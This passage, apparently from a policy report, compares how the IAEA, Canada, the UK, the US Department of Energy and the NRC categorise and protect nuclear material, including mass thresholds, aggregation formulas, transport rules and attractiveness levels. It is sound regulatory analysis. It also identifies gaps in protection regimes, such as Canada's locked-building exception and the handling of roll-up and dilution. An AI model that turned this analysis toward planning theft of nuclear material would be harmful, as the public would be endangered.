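The required measures apply to a place, so an operator has to decide which material there counts as one holding. The IAEA's older guidance suggested adding up the material in buildings within a "small area". The 2018 guide has a better test, which counts material together if an adversary could take it all in a single attack. In its example, two Category II buildings with 4 kg of HEU each become Category I if one group of thieves could empty both.

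The operator can argue against adding together the amounts of nuclear material in two buildings if a theft from both is unlikely. This might be because each building has its own protection system and the guards could deal with attacks on both, or because different employees run each building, so no single insider has access to both. The regulator has to approve the argument.

Different materials can also count together. The category table has no formula for this, but the guide offers one, based on the table's limits. A mixed holding is Category I if:

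(plutonium + uranium-233) ÷ 2 kg + uranium-235 in HEU ÷ 5 kg ≥ 1

Each fraction is the amount of one material at the site divided by the Category I threshold for that material. For a vault with 1.5 kg of plutonium and 4 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, the sum is 0.75 + 0.8 = 1.55. This is above 1, so the vault is Category I, although each material is Category II by itself.

If the sum is below 1, the operator repeats the calculation with the Category II limits and then, if necessary, the Category III limits. For example, a holding of 0.5 kg of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU has a Category I sum of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is below 1. With the Category II limits of 500 g and 1 kg, the sum is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the holding is Category II. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent has no Category I limit, so no amount of it adds to the Category I sum.

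The guide's second formula uses each material's share of the total mass but is mathematically equivalent to the first. States may use a different method.

The category of used fuel also depends on how much plutonium is at the location. The IAEA confirms that power reactor fuel rises to Category II after use because of the plutonium in it, typically around 1 percent of its weight. A storage pond usually contains far more than 2 kg of plutonium, which would be Category I without the one-level reduction for radiation. A laboratory that examines a few used fuel rods may have less than 2 kg, and the state can then treat the rods as Category III.

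#### Small holdings and consolidation

These rules give operators with little material a reason to keep their holdings small. A laboratory with 950 g of uranium-235 in HEU is in Category III. Another 100 g would move it to Category II, which requires a perimeter barrier, a staffed alarm station and round-the-clock guards. Unless the laboratory really needs the extra material, it will probably do without it or send some of what it has back first. It can't avoid the Category II requirements by moving 100 g next door, because aggregation counts the material in both places together.

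Operators have an incentive to keep Category I material together. The category has no upper limit, so adding 50 kg to a Category I vault does not raise its category, whereas a new site would need its own barriers, alarm station and guards. A state with Category I material at five sites could save a good deal of money by moving it all to one.

The incentive to consolidate material is mostly good, since it leaves fewer sites to defend and makes strong protection affordable at those that remain. But consolidation requires shipments, and a successful theft from a remaining site could be much larger. Under the table, an operator that reduces its plutonium from 500 kg to 50 kg also stays in Category I, with the same requirements, although the smaller stock would limit the worst possible loss.

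The IAEA mentions other ways to lower the risk, such as replacing material with a type less attractive to thieves. It also suggests that states consider dilution when they set categories, partly to encourage operators to process and store material in less attractive forms.

### Transport

A shipment lacks most of the barriers that protect material at a site, so its protection depends more on planning, secrecy and communication. For all three categories, INFCIRC/225 recommends keeping journeys short, avoiding predictable schedules and limiting the number of people who know the details. For Category I, the strictest recommendations include sending material by sea on a dedicated ship and by air on a cargo aircraft with no other freight.

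The IAEA also recommends a transport protection system when an operator moves Category I or II material between protected areas within a site.

The binding list for international transport is in Annex I of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has copied word for word into its own rules, available from FindLaw (2025). It is much shorter than the recommendations:

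| | INFCIRC/225 recommends | Annex I requires |
|---|---|---|
| Category III | Advance notice to the receiver, and locks or seals | Prior arrangements among sender, receiver and carrier, and an agreement on when, where and how responsibility passes between them |
| Category II | Also an approved security plan, surveillance of the cargo and two-way communication | The same as for Category III |
| Category I | Also guards with the shipment and a control centre that tracks it | Also constant surveillance by escorts, and close communication with response forces |

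Annex I sets the same requirements for Categories II and III while a shipment is moving, but different ones when it stops for storage on the way. During storage, Category III material needs only an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices and a barrier with few entry points, or equivalent protection. Category I material needs the same protection as Category II, plus trustworthiness checks on anyone with access and guards in close communication with a response force. INFCIRC/225 is stricter about trustworthiness checks, recommending them at fixed sites for Category II as well as Category I.

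Annex I also has a rule for natural uranium, which has no category in the table. For shipments of more than 500 kg, other than ore or ore residue, the sender must give advance notice of the means of transport and the expected arrival time, and the receiver must confirm delivery. The rule seems intended to ensure that someone notices if a shipment goes missing, since it would do little to stop an armed robbery.

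The main difference between the two texts is that Annex I sets no performance standard. It requires escorts for Category I shipments but specifies neither a design basis threat they must be able to defeat nor a test of whether they could. A state could therefore comply with an escort too weak to resist a serious attack, although Annex I does require close communication with response forces.

### What is binding

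Article 3 of the Convention requires each party to apply the Annex I levels to international shipments on its territory. According to a Commonwealth Secretariat guide to implementing the counter-terrorism conventions, this duty also covers ships and aircraft under the party's jurisdiction carrying material to or from that state, though the wording on jurisdiction is far from clear.

*The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* also covers some shipments involving countries that have not joined it. A party may not import material from a non-party without assurances that the shipment will have Annex I protection. It must get similar assurances "as far as practicable" before it lets material cross its territory between two non-parties. A shipment between two parts of the same country also needs Annex I protection if it passes through international waters or airspace.

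The amended Convention also covers domestic sites, but much more generally. Parties must set up a physical protection regime and apply the twelve fundamental principles, including the graded approach, as far as is reasonable and practicable. The Annex I levels still apply only to international transport, so the Convention itself does not require a fence or an alarm station for plutonium that stays in domestic storage.

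The detailed measures for each category come from INFCIRC/225, which becomes binding through supply agreements or national law. In its guidance, the IAEA uses "should" for measures that member states agree are necessary, but it accepts equivalent alternatives.

Supply agreements also explain why the fifth revision is so detailed. The IAEA was building a series of security documents in which recommendations would be fairly general and separate guides would explain how to apply them. Everton and colleagues wrote that a text fully in line with this plan would have lost much of the detail on protecting each category. The drafters kept the detail because governments that had made INFCIRC/225 a condition of trade might otherwise have had a standard too vague to hold their customers to.

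### Who checks

National regulators do most of the checking. Before nuclear material arrives at a new site, the regulator should review and approve the operator's security plan, which then becomes a condition of the licence. If the plan has shortcomings, the regulator can refuse the licence or grant it with a deadline for correcting them.

The regulator should carry out inspections, some without notice and some outside normal working hours. It can decide how many based on the material's category, the possible consequences of sabotage, the threat and the operator's record. When inspectors find a weakness, the operator should put temporary measures in place until it fixes the problem. The regulator also needs to be independent of anyone who promotes nuclear energy, since promoters have an interest in keeping security costs down.

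Suppliers can sometimes check a site's physical protection themselves. Everton and colleagues describe a US-India arrangement that allows consultation visits to certain Indian plants that reprocess used fuel. Visitors can look at the perimeter of the protected area, the entry points and the central alarm station, and the two sides then write a confidential report.

The IAEA sends advisory missions through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) only when a country invites them. The experts usually examine the country's laws and its regulator's work, visit one or more sites, and compare what they find with the Convention and the IAEA's guidance. They then make recommendations and suggestions and identify good practices that other countries could copy. The government can invite a follow-up mission to review what has changed.

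A mission does not certify a site or impose penalties, and its report is confidential unless the government publishes it. Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to show foreign experts its weak points, but neighbouring countries, which could suffer from a theft, often cannot learn what the experts found or whether anyone acted on it.

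## Canada and the United Kingdom: two ways of applying the table

Canada and the United Kingdom both start from the IAEA table but use it differently. Canada includes the table in a binding regulation and sets security measures for each category. In the UK, the category determines what an operator's security must achieve, and the operator has to show the regulator that its own arrangements can do so.

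The contrast between the two countries was sharper before 30 October 2025, when Canada replaced its Nuclear Security Regulations, which dated from 2000, with new ones that give operators more choice. Sites that already had a licence that day stay under the old regulations until the end of October 2027.

### Canada's schedule

The new schedule has the same mass limits as the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2000), and for unirradiated material both match the IAEA table.

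Canada categorizes used fuel differently from the IAEA table, which puts ordinary used power reactor fuel in Category II without giving a mass. The schedule in the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025) categorizes the fuel by how much plutonium it contains. More than 500 g is Category II, and anything over 15 g up to 500 g is Category III. A laboratory with 40 kg of used fuel that is 1 percent plutonium has 400 g of plutonium, which is Category III. A power station's storage pond holds far more than 500 g, which is Category II. Canada's limit is stricter than the one in the IAEA's 2018 guide, which would let a state treat used fuel with less than 2 kg of plutonium as Category III.

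The schedule also has its own rule for adding up material. Quantities of the same kind at a facility count together, but a quantity counts separately if it is more than 1,000 m from any other or is in a locked building or a similarly resistant structure.

The 1,000 m rule is useful because the IAEA never defined the "small area" within which buildings should count together. The exception for locked buildings is harder to defend. Two locked stores 50 m apart with 1.5 kg of plutonium each are two Category II holdings in Canada, even if one group of thieves could empty both. Under the IAEA's test they would be a single Category I holding of 3 kg. Hardly anyone keeps plutonium in an unlocked building, so the exception, read literally, could exempt most of the buildings the rule would otherwise cover.

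Canada kept the one-category reduction for fuel that gives off more than 1 gray per hour at 1 metre, but the operator must now confirm the radiation level in writing to the regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC). The schedule has no warning like the IAEA's about attackers who are willing to die.

### What Canada requires for each category

In Canada, any facility with Category I or II material is a "high-security site". This includes the nuclear power stations, because used fuel counts as such material. According to the *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025), published in the Canada Gazette with the CNSC's analysis of their effects, five licence holders run 13 such sites.

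At all of these sites, operators must be able to make an "effective intervention", meaning a response quick and strong enough to prevent the removal of nuclear material. The CNSC tells operators the design basis threat, and they must also assess the threats to their own site at least every five years. They must run a security drill at least every 30 days and, every two years, a larger exercise with the police or military force that would come to their aid.

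Category II material must be kept in a protected area with a physical barrier around it. The perimeter must have either at least two independent means of detecting an intruder, so that detection continues if one fails, or an officer watching it continuously. People entering must pass two identity checks, one of them biometric, and officers search them on the way in and out.

For Category I material, the Government of Canada also requires an inner area in an enclosed structure at least 5 m from the perimeter barrier. The structure must prevent a thief who reaches the material from leaving with it before the response arrives. Two authorized people must act together to open the structure from outside, and the two-person rule applies inside.

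Category III material can be kept in a protected area or in any other area with measures for detection, delay and response. This is stricter than INFCIRC/225, whose recommendations for Category III do not include delay.

Some of the new measures follow from a 2015 IAEA advisory mission, which gave Canada 3 recommendations and 30 suggestions. One concerned the central alarm station, where a single operator could have switched off a security measure. Canada now requires a second person or an equivalent safeguard.

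### The UK: from inventory to outcome

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees civil nuclear security in the UK under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003. These regulations have their own category table with only two categories, "Category I/II" and "Category III". A kilogram of separated plutonium is therefore in the same legal category as a tonne.

The UK table covers more materials than the IAEA's. An industry guide, the Safety Directors' Forum's *Material Categorisation and Vital Areas Identification* (2025), lists plutonium, uranium-233, uranium-235, americium and neptunium-237. Americium and neptunium are heavy elements that form in reactors alongside plutonium. The guide describes nuclear material as substances that someone could credibly use in an improvised nuclear explosive, which is presumably why the UK includes americium and neptunium.

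An operator starts by listing all the radioactive material on the premises. The 2003 regulations require the operator to add up all the material of each kind across the site, even if it is stored far apart or behind locked doors.

The operator then assigns categories. ONR's *Categorisation for Theft* (2025), a guide for its inspectors, refers them to a more detailed table than the one in the law. ONR treats Categories I and II separately and adds a Category IV for amounts below Category III. Material below Category III also needs a second grade for its possible use in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactivity without a nuclear explosion. Material in Category III or above doesn't need this grade because the risk of its use in a nuclear weapon determines its protection.

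ONR has an alternative table for low- and intermediate-level waste that takes account of dilution, dispersion and form. If plutonium is spread through a sludge or set in cement, a thief would have to take a large amount of waste and then separate the plutonium from it. The operator has to show that its waste meets the criteria. The two UK guides differ on this point, because the Safety Directors' Forum describes the category as depending strictly on the total amount of material, however diluted it is.

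The category for theft and a separate category for sabotage together determine the security outcome the operator must achieve. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) describes these outcomes in annexes that ONR has removed from the public version. The annexes also describe the typical features of a system that would achieve each one, but an operator can propose a different system if it can justify it.

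Finally, the operator designs the system and tests it with a vulnerability assessment, which can include a force-on-force exercise. ONR decides whether to approve the resulting security plan. *Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Safety Directors' Forum, advises operators to repeat the assessment whenever the category or the design basis threat changes.

#### Why a strong vault no longer lowers the category

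Before ONR introduced these principles in 2017, UK operators could argue for a lower category on the grounds that they protected the material well. ONR gives the example of Category III material that an operator protected as Category IV because it was in robust vaults and a thief would have had to remove a great deal of it. ONR considers this reasonable for the time. Each category had a standard set of measures designed for the most attractive material, and operators avoided excessive measures by arguing for a lower category.

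ONR now tells inspectors that such reductions are inappropriate and can lead to inadequate security. The operator already gets credit for a strong vault when it shows that its system achieves the outcome. If the vault also lowered the category, it would count twice, once by making the target easier and again by helping the operator meet it.

Canada's exception for locked buildings has a similar flaw, since a lock is a protective measure and should not affect how dangerous the material is. ONR also asks operators to consider an employee who takes small amounts from several buildings over a long period, and locks would do little to stop an employee who has the keys.

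### One inventory, two results

Suppose a site has the following material:

- 1.2 kg of separated plutonium in each of two locked buildings, 200 m apart
- used power reactor fuel containing 50 kg of plutonium and giving off more than 1 gray per hour at 1 metre
- cemented waste with 600 g of plutonium spread through it, in a locked store and with little radiation
- enough separated neptunium-237 to count under UK law

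| Material | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | Category II in each building | Category I/II in law, and Category I under ONR's guidance if one attack could take it all |
| Used fuel | Category II | Category III |
| Cemented waste | Category II | A lower category if it meets ONR's criteria for waste |
| Neptunium-237 | No category | Category III or I/II, depending on the mass |

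Neither country is stricter throughout. They differ most on the separated plutonium, the most dangerous material on the site. In Canada it needs a protected area but no inner area. If the operator moved all 2.4 kg into one building, it would become Category I and need the inner area as well. The Canadian rule therefore gives an operator with a few kilograms of plutonium a reason to keep it in several places rather than consolidate it. The CNSC could still object, because the operator's system has to defeat the design basis threat whatever the category.

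Canada's schedule has no row that takes dilution into account, so waste containing 600 g of plutonium in cement is in the same category as 600 g of pure metal. The schedule also omits neptunium. A Canadian rule for other radioactive substances can still cover it, but that rule depends on how much harm the radiation could do, which is a poor guide to neptunium's value for a weapon.

Used fuel looks like the weak point in the UK's approach. The Safety Directors' Forum explains that any amount of nuclear material above the radiation limit is Category III, so 50 kg of plutonium in used fuel ranks below 1.2 kg in a locked room. ONR shares the IAEA's concern about attackers who are willing to die. It asks inspectors to be cautious when the dose rate is close to the limit, especially if the radioactivity will fade during the life of the store.

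In practice the fuel would probably get much more protection than Category III suggests, because of the risk of sabotage. The UK treats an area as a "vital area" if an attack there could give someone at the site perimeter a dose above 30 millisieverts (mSv). The term can mislead anyone comparing countries, because the Forum equates a UK vital area with an IAEA "protected area". A Canadian pond and a British one could therefore have similar fences for different reasons.

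### Fixed rules and outcomes

The main advantage of Canada's approach is that anyone can check it. Members of the public and inspectors alike can read the schedule, work out the material's category and look up where it has to be kept. Each clause that an operator might break has its own penalty. Keeping Category I or II material outside its proper area falls in the highest of the three penalty classes.

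The UK system is harder to follow, even for the people who have to use it. The Safety Directors' Forum says ONR's expectations for contaminated and activated material (material made radioactive by neutrons) are hard to follow, and it expects sites to use somewhat different schemes as a result. Small operators also have to design and justify a system when a list of measures might have been enough. ONR's *Guide for Smaller Dutyholders to the Application of the Security Assessment Principles* acknowledges the effort this takes at sites with low-category material. Because the annexes are withheld, outsiders cannot tell what outcome a given category requires.

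The best evidence on the other side comes from Canada's regulator, the CNSC, which reviewed its old regulations and found them "overly prescriptive". They imposed the same specific barriers on large and small reactors and prevented operators from using newer technology that would have worked as well or better. The first draft of the replacement, published in 2022, had the same problem. It would have required two barriers around every protected area, and operators objected that a second one would be costly and take up space they might need for expansion. The final version requires one barrier, along with other measures that give responders enough time to arrive.

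The CNSC also expects the new regulations to save money, with benefits of C$221.5 million between 2025 and 2036 against costs of C$141.3 million. But C$196.8 million of the benefits would come from employing fewer security staff at small modular reactors, most of which have not been built yet. The estimate assumes that each reactor could do without five guard posts, which take about 25 people to fill around the clock, at a cost of nearly C$3.6 million a year. If Canada builds one such reactor or none, the regulations would have a net cost of C$101.1 million.

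These figures give little indication of whether the sites will be more secure. The CNSC expects a lower risk of theft and sabotage but could not quantify the reduction because incidents are so rare. During the consultation, operators supported the change but wanted to know what the CNSC would accept as sufficient. Environmental groups and members of the public wanted assurance that security would not get weaker. The CNSC plans to answer the operators in guidance documents. If operators treat the guidance as a checklist, the new system could end up much like the old one.

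There is a good case for combining the two approaches, with fixed rules for the category and flexible ones for the measures. Two kilograms of plutonium are equally dangerous at any site, so there is little reason for the category to depend on an operator's argument. But the right barrier depends on the ground around it and how far away the police are. Both countries already combine the approaches to some extent.

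Flexible measures also require more of operators and regulators. ONR wrote in 2017 that it could move away from prescription only because operators had become much better at managing security since 2003. Canada is making the same move just as companies prepare to build new kinds of reactor. Under the new rules, a high-security site can operate without its own armed response force if the operator gives the CNSC 90 days' notice and shows that other measures, such as stronger barriers and an outside force, would still stop an attack. The clause does not mention approval, so a lot depends on how closely the CNSC examines the operator's case in those 90 days.

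## The US Department of Energy: adding attractiveness levels

The US Department of Energy holds nuclear material in almost every form, from finished weapon components to contaminated sludge. Two kilograms of plutonium would be far more useful to a thief as pure metal than spread thinly through drums of residue, but the IAEA table puts both in Category I. The department therefore considers the material's form as well as its type and mass. It assigns each form an attractiveness level from A to E, based on how directly a thief could use the material for a weapon.

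The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), an order known as DOE O 474.2A, set out the levels until 5 August 2026. The department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), or DOE O 470.7, then replaced that order and seven others but kept the same mass limits. Private contractors run most of the department's sites, and an old order continues to bind them until the department changes their contracts. *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, part of the contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, records the switch on 18 August, less than two weeks later.

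### The graded safeguards table

The department calls its version of the category table the graded safeguards table. The copy below has shortened descriptions.

| Attractiveness level | Material | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assembled weapons and test devices | All | Any quantity | – | – | – |
| B: pure products, such as weapon components and metal ingots | Plutonium, uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 0.4 kg to under 2 kg | 0.2 kg to under 0.4 kg | Under 0.2 kg |
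| | Uranium-235 | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to under 5 kg | 0.4 kg to under 1 kg | Under 0.4 kg |
| C: high-grade materials, such as oxides, fuel elements and alloys | Plutonium, uranium-233 | 6 kg or more | 2 kg to under 6 kg | 0.4 kg to under 2 kg | Under 0.4 kg |
| | Uranium-235 | 20 kg or more | 6 kg to under 20 kg | 2 kg to under 6 kg | Under 2 kg |
| D: low-grade materials, such as dilute solutions and residues that need extensive reprocessing | Plutonium, uranium-233 | – | 16 kg or more | 3 kg to under 16 kg | Under 3 kg |
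| | Uranium-235 | – | 50 kg or more | 8 kg to under 50 kg | Under 8 kg |
| E: everything else, such as highly irradiated material and very dilute solutions | All | – | – | – | Any reportable quantity |

The uranium-235 rows also apply to neptunium-237 and two isotopes of americium, once these are separated from other material. The UK covers these elements too.

For pure products, Category I starts at the same masses as in the IAEA table, 2 kg of plutonium and 5 kg of uranium-235. At level C, it starts at 6 kg and 20 kg, and level D has no Category I.

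Category IV, which the IAEA does not have, covers small amounts of attractive material, down to the smallest quantity that a site has to report (usually 1 gram). It also covers level E material in any amount, however large. All uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, including HALEU, is level E.

The table also fills the gap for dilute uranium-233 that Forsberg and colleagues found in the international rules. Uranium with less than 10 percent uranium-233 is level E, a slightly stricter cut-off than the 12 percent they proposed. Uranium with 3 percent uranium-233 can be Category I under the IAEA's rules but is always Category IV under the department's. If uranium contains both uranium-233 and uranium-235, and at least 10 percent of it is uranium-233, the operator applies the stricter uranium-233 limits to the combined amount of the two isotopes.

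### The same 4 kg at three levels

Suppose three rooms each contain 4 kg of plutonium in a different form.

| Form of the plutonium | Attractiveness level | Department of Energy category | IAEA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal ingots | B | I | I |
| Oxide | C | II | I |
| Residues that need extensive reprocessing | D | III | I |

The category drops one step with each level. The same 4 kg in highly irradiated fuel would be level E and Category IV.

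Such differences affected the protection a site needed under the Department of Energy's order *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Material and Vital Equipment* (1988). The metal would have needed a material access area, the department's name for an inner area, inside a protected area. The guards had to be able to stop attackers before they could finish. The oxide would also have needed a protected area and alarmed storage, but no material access area. The residues would have needed only a locked room, with an alarm or regular patrols, in a fenced area with controlled entry.

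The category also affects how often staff must count the material. The 2023 order set a normal interval of two months for Category I and II material in processing areas, six months for Category III and two years for Category IV. Moving material from Category II to Category III therefore cut the counts from six a year to two. Each count can halt production, because work in the area normally cannot restart until staff have reconciled the results with the records.

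### Combining items in one place

Most rooms contain more than one form of material, so the department has rules for adding the different forms together. The 2023 order set out these rules in full, but the 2026 order keeps only the conversion factors and refers operators to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Materials Control and Accountability* (2011) for the rest. That document is a technical standard, which does not create requirements unless an order or contract adopts it.

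The operator first adds up all the material of the same type and level. If a room has plutonium at both level B and level C, the operator converts the total into an "effective quantity":

effective quantity = level B plutonium + (level C plutonium ÷ 3)

The operator then compares the result with the limits for level B. The same formula applies to uranium-233, but for uranium-235 the divisor is 4. Each divisor is the ratio between the Category I limits at the two levels, which is 6 kg to 2 kg for uranium-233 and 20 kg to 5 kg for uranium-235.

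A room with 1 kg of plutonium metal and 4 kg of plutonium in oxide has an effective quantity of 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 kg. That puts the room in Category I, although the metal and the oxide would each be Category II alone. The sum excludes Level D material. If the room also contained 4 kg of plutonium in Level D residues, the operator would categorize the residues separately as Category III and apply the highest category to the whole room, which would remain Category I.

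The formula applies only when the level B material alone reaches Category III, which for plutonium means 200 g. Below that, the operator looks up each level separately. A room with 5.9 kg of plutonium in oxide and 199 g in metal is therefore Category II. Adding one gram of metal makes the formula apply, and the result of 2.17 kg puts the room in Category I. Adding levels to the table creates more jumps of this kind.

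The department does not add quantities of different elements together. The operator finds the category for each element and uses the highest. A vault with 1.5 kg of plutonium metal and 4 kg of uranium-235 in HEU metal is Category II under the department's rules but Category I under the IAEA's formula. The IAEA's result seems the better guide to what the site could lose, since one group of thieves could take both materials.

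#### Roll-up

The department uses the term "roll-up" for the possibility that a thief could collect small amounts from several places that together fall into a higher category. An example in the 2011 standard has three Category III areas inside one protected area. Each area holds 199 g of plutonium at level B, and the three hold 1,800 g, 1,800 g and 660 g at level C. The combined effective quantity is 597 + (4,260 ÷ 3) = 2,017 g, just enough for Category I. According to the standard, removing 600 g of the level C plutonium would bring the total back below the limit.

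Under the standard, a site must protect the combined total unless a vulnerability assessment shows that nobody could credibly collect it. The 2026 order is looser. Sites must consider roll-up when the attacker they plan for could gather the material in one place and complete the attack, and a federal security official for the site decides which holdings need the analysis and how rigorous it should be.

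### From an exception to a table

The idea of grading material by its form is older than the department. In *Safeguards Material Attractiveness Level Criteria*, Jewell, Martin and colleagues (2000) traced it to a 1961 security standard of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear weapons programme. The standard sorted material into three grades by how difficult it would be to prepare for use in an explosive. The commission's later manuals dropped these grades, and sites typically gave scrap the same control and accounting as finished product.

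The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Materials* (1979) set categories by type, enrichment and mass. Category I began at 2 kg of plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, whatever the form. The order's formula for combining these materials multiplied the mass of plutonium and uranium-233 by 2.5 before adding the mass of uranium-235, which is mathematically equivalent to the formula the IAEA now suggests.

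The material's form affected the required protection only through exceptions. A site could reduce protection for material it had declared as waste, or for material mixed with something radioactive enough to deliver about 100 rem per hour at 1 metre (roughly the IAEA's 1 gray per hour). It could also reduce protection if the material's form, or the equipment that contained it, protected it about as well as the normal measures would. Each site had to use its security plan to justify any reduction.

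A companion order in 1980 introduced the first attractiveness levels, A for directly usable material and B for material that needed limited processing. The levels applied only within Category I, so they could not move material to a lower category. Jewell and colleagues noted that a site could therefore be Category I with very little material, at substantial expense.

In 1987 the department set up a task force to rewrite its security orders. The committee on material control decided that mass alone was not enough and considered other factors, including composition, radiation, bulk, packaging, and the processing a thief would have to do. After meeting with weapon engineers and specialists on possible attackers, it produced the five attractiveness levels. The mass limits in the 1988 table were essentially the same as today's.

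The new table moved 4 kg of plutonium in oxide from Category I to Category II. It also ended the adding together of quantities of different elements, a change that Jewell and colleagues list without giving a reason. The United States later took the idea of attractiveness levels to Russia through a joint programme to improve the protection of nuclear material there.

### Sorting real mixtures and residues

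The five levels are easy to apply to a weapon or a metal ingot. In the 1990s, Wilkey of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Crawford of the department's headquarters explained in *Graded Safeguards* that the levels are much harder to apply to the material that accumulated during decades of weapons production.

Sorting this material had become urgent because the military was returning weapons faster than before, the department had few new places to store their contents, and it was also trying to consolidate its stocks. Space suitable for Category I and II material was scarce. Nobody had formally studied the attractiveness of large quantities of the material already stored there, including fuel scrap, alloy ingots and process residues.

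The department's guide had a decision tree for assigning material to an attractiveness level based on factors such as enrichment, concentration and radiation. Wilkey and Crawford called its numerical limits "relatively arbitrary" and warned that applying them strictly could put material in a higher level than was warranted.

A small difference in concentration can change a material's category. A solid with more than 10 percent plutonium by weight is at least level C, and one with less is level D. Material containing 4 kg of plutonium weighs about 36 kg at 11 percent and about 44 kg at 9 percent. The extra 8 kg would hardly affect whether a theft succeeded, but the material drops from Category II to Category III. The NRC's proposed dilution factor has the same problem because it also depends on concentration.

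The boundary between levels C and D has the largest effect on cost. Category II starts at 2 kg of plutonium at level C and 16 kg at level D. For uranium-235, it starts at 6 kg and 50 kg respectively.

#### Three cases

Wilkey and Crawford knew of two studies that had departed from the decision tree, one by Sandia and one by Los Alamos, both department laboratories. Each study examined unused reactor fuel that contained uranium carbide in graphite. The tree put both fuels in level C, but the researchers assigned them to level D because of how much fuel a thief would have to move and how much extra work the graphite would cause. For a store with 20 kg of uranium-235, this change lowers the category from I to III.

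A third study moved plutonium metal in pieces under 5 g from level B to level C because a thief would need an extra step to use it.

The reasoning in these cases is sensible, but all three lowered the level, partly because Wilkey and Crawford were looking for cases where the tree was too strict. This result would also be expected because a site that pays for guards has little reason to commission a study that might raise a level.

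#### What should not count

Wilkey and Crawford set one firm limit on such arguments. They held that attractiveness is a property of the material, so the protection around it should not affect the level. New storage units from the Y-12 plant, or cameras that continuously monitor the containers, might justify lighter measures elsewhere at a site, but the material inside would be just as useful to a thief. Material stuck in pipes and vessels was likewise hard to reach but no less attractive. Britain's ONR later took a similar position on strong vaults. The 1979 order, by contrast, had let a site count secure containment in the same way as an unattractive form.

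The department has not kept to the principle entirely. Its 2011 standard lets a site take an item's weight into account if moving the item requires special equipment that the site keeps locked and alarmed. This allowance therefore depends on a security measure as well as a property of the item.

The standard is stricter about radiation. It defines material as highly irradiated if the radiation would very probably make a theft fail, so the site has to estimate whether thieves would be incapacitated before they finished. This deals with the main objection to the IAEA's fixed limit of 1 gray per hour, but it replaces a measurement with a judgement about what thieves would do and how long they would take.

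Wilkey and Crawford concluded that the department needed a more detailed guide for mixtures and residues. In 2000 Jewell and colleagues still found the boundaries between levels C and D and between D and E unclear, although they considered the higher boundaries sound. They also wanted better rules for old spent fuel that has lost some of its self-protection.

### The "figure of merit" studies

Charles Bathke and fellow physicists at Los Alamos later tried to make attractiveness ratings more rigorous by calculating a "figure of merit" for each material. This score combines several physical properties, including the amount needed for a chain reaction, the heat the material gives off and the strength of its radiation. The scores fall into bands that correspond roughly to the department's levels.

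Bathke and colleagues applied the method to the products of several ways of reprocessing used fuel. Some of these processes leave the plutonium mixed with other elements, and their supporters had hoped the mixtures would be unattractive enough to need less protection. Bathke and colleagues found that neither this mixing nor the plutonium's origin in power reactors, rather than weapons production, justified lighter security in any fuel cycle they examined. This supports the IAEA's decision to treat nearly all plutonium alike.

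The score is less helpful for the problem Wilkey and Crawford described, because it measures how useful a material would be once a thief had it in a usable form. With a drum of residue, the main obstacle is getting the material into that form.

### What the extra variable buys and costs

The main benefit is cheaper protection for scrap and waste. A store with 15 kg of plutonium in low-grade residues is Category III, but if the category depended on mass alone, it would need the same protection as 15 kg of metal. Jewell and colleagues judged that attractiveness levels had directed more of the department's effort to the most dangerous material. Neither they nor Wilkey and Crawford estimated the savings in dollars, but the savings are probably large for any site with a lot of residue, because it can be kept in a locked room instead of a material access area.

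The levels also give operators an incentive to make material less useful to thieves. Converting metal into a less attractive form can move it to a lower category, which reflects a real drop in the danger.

An operator can also save money by changing only the paperwork. Jewell and colleagues reported that many sites reduced safeguards on material before disposing of it as waste, because they planned to dispose of it. The plan did not make the material any less attractive. A department manual from the 1990s stated that material was not exempt from safeguards merely because it was no longer needed, but Jewell and colleagues thought the policy still needed clarifying.

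The other drawback is that somebody has to judge each difficult case. Two laboratories can agree on a residue's mass and enrichment and still disagree about whether it needs "extensive" reprocessing. The 2023 order gave the final decision in such disputes to the site's federal security official, who also accepts the security risk on the government's behalf.

#### More decisions at each site

The 2026 order leaves more of these judgements to individual sites. Under a new footnote to the table, the descriptions of the levels are only examples, and each site should add its own to its plan for controlling nuclear material. The site's federal security official approves the plan and decides how often staff count the material.

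The assumed attacker can vary as well. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons programme, still starts from a common design basis threat. Other parts of the department now write their own description of the attacker for each site. Two sites with Category II material could therefore prepare for quite different attacks.

The department's Office of Nuclear Energy had made a similar change a year earlier. Under the department's *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025), a site's security plan counts as approved if the responsible official raises no objection within five business days. But that order also requires the official to consult a departmental committee on material risk before deciding on roll-up. The 2026 order makes this consultation optional.

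The department presents the changes as a way to free scientists from outdated and duplicative rules. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), it promises that security will remain rigorous and cites more than three decades of outside reviews that found its directives too complex.

A short national list cannot describe every residue, so Wilkey and Crawford wanted a more detailed guide for the whole department, which would have helped sites classify materials consistently. There is a reasonable argument for leaving decisions about attractiveness to sites, since the people who work with a material usually know best how hard it would be to use, but sites may then judge the same material differently. Jewell and colleagues had already found that vague rules on roll-up led sites to apply safeguards inconsistently. If one site classes a residue as level D and another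 as level C, a shipment containing 4 kg of plutonium could leave the first as Category III and arrive at the second as Category II.

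## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: formula quantities and the attempt to count dilution

The NRC's categories for civilian sites depend only on the type of material, its enrichment and its mass. Residues containing 4 kg of plutonium are Category III at a Department of Energy site but Category I at a company with an NRC licence. In 2008, NRC staff first proposed taking the material's form into account. They later settled on dilution as the main measure of form, but the proposal has not become a rule.

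### The formula quantity

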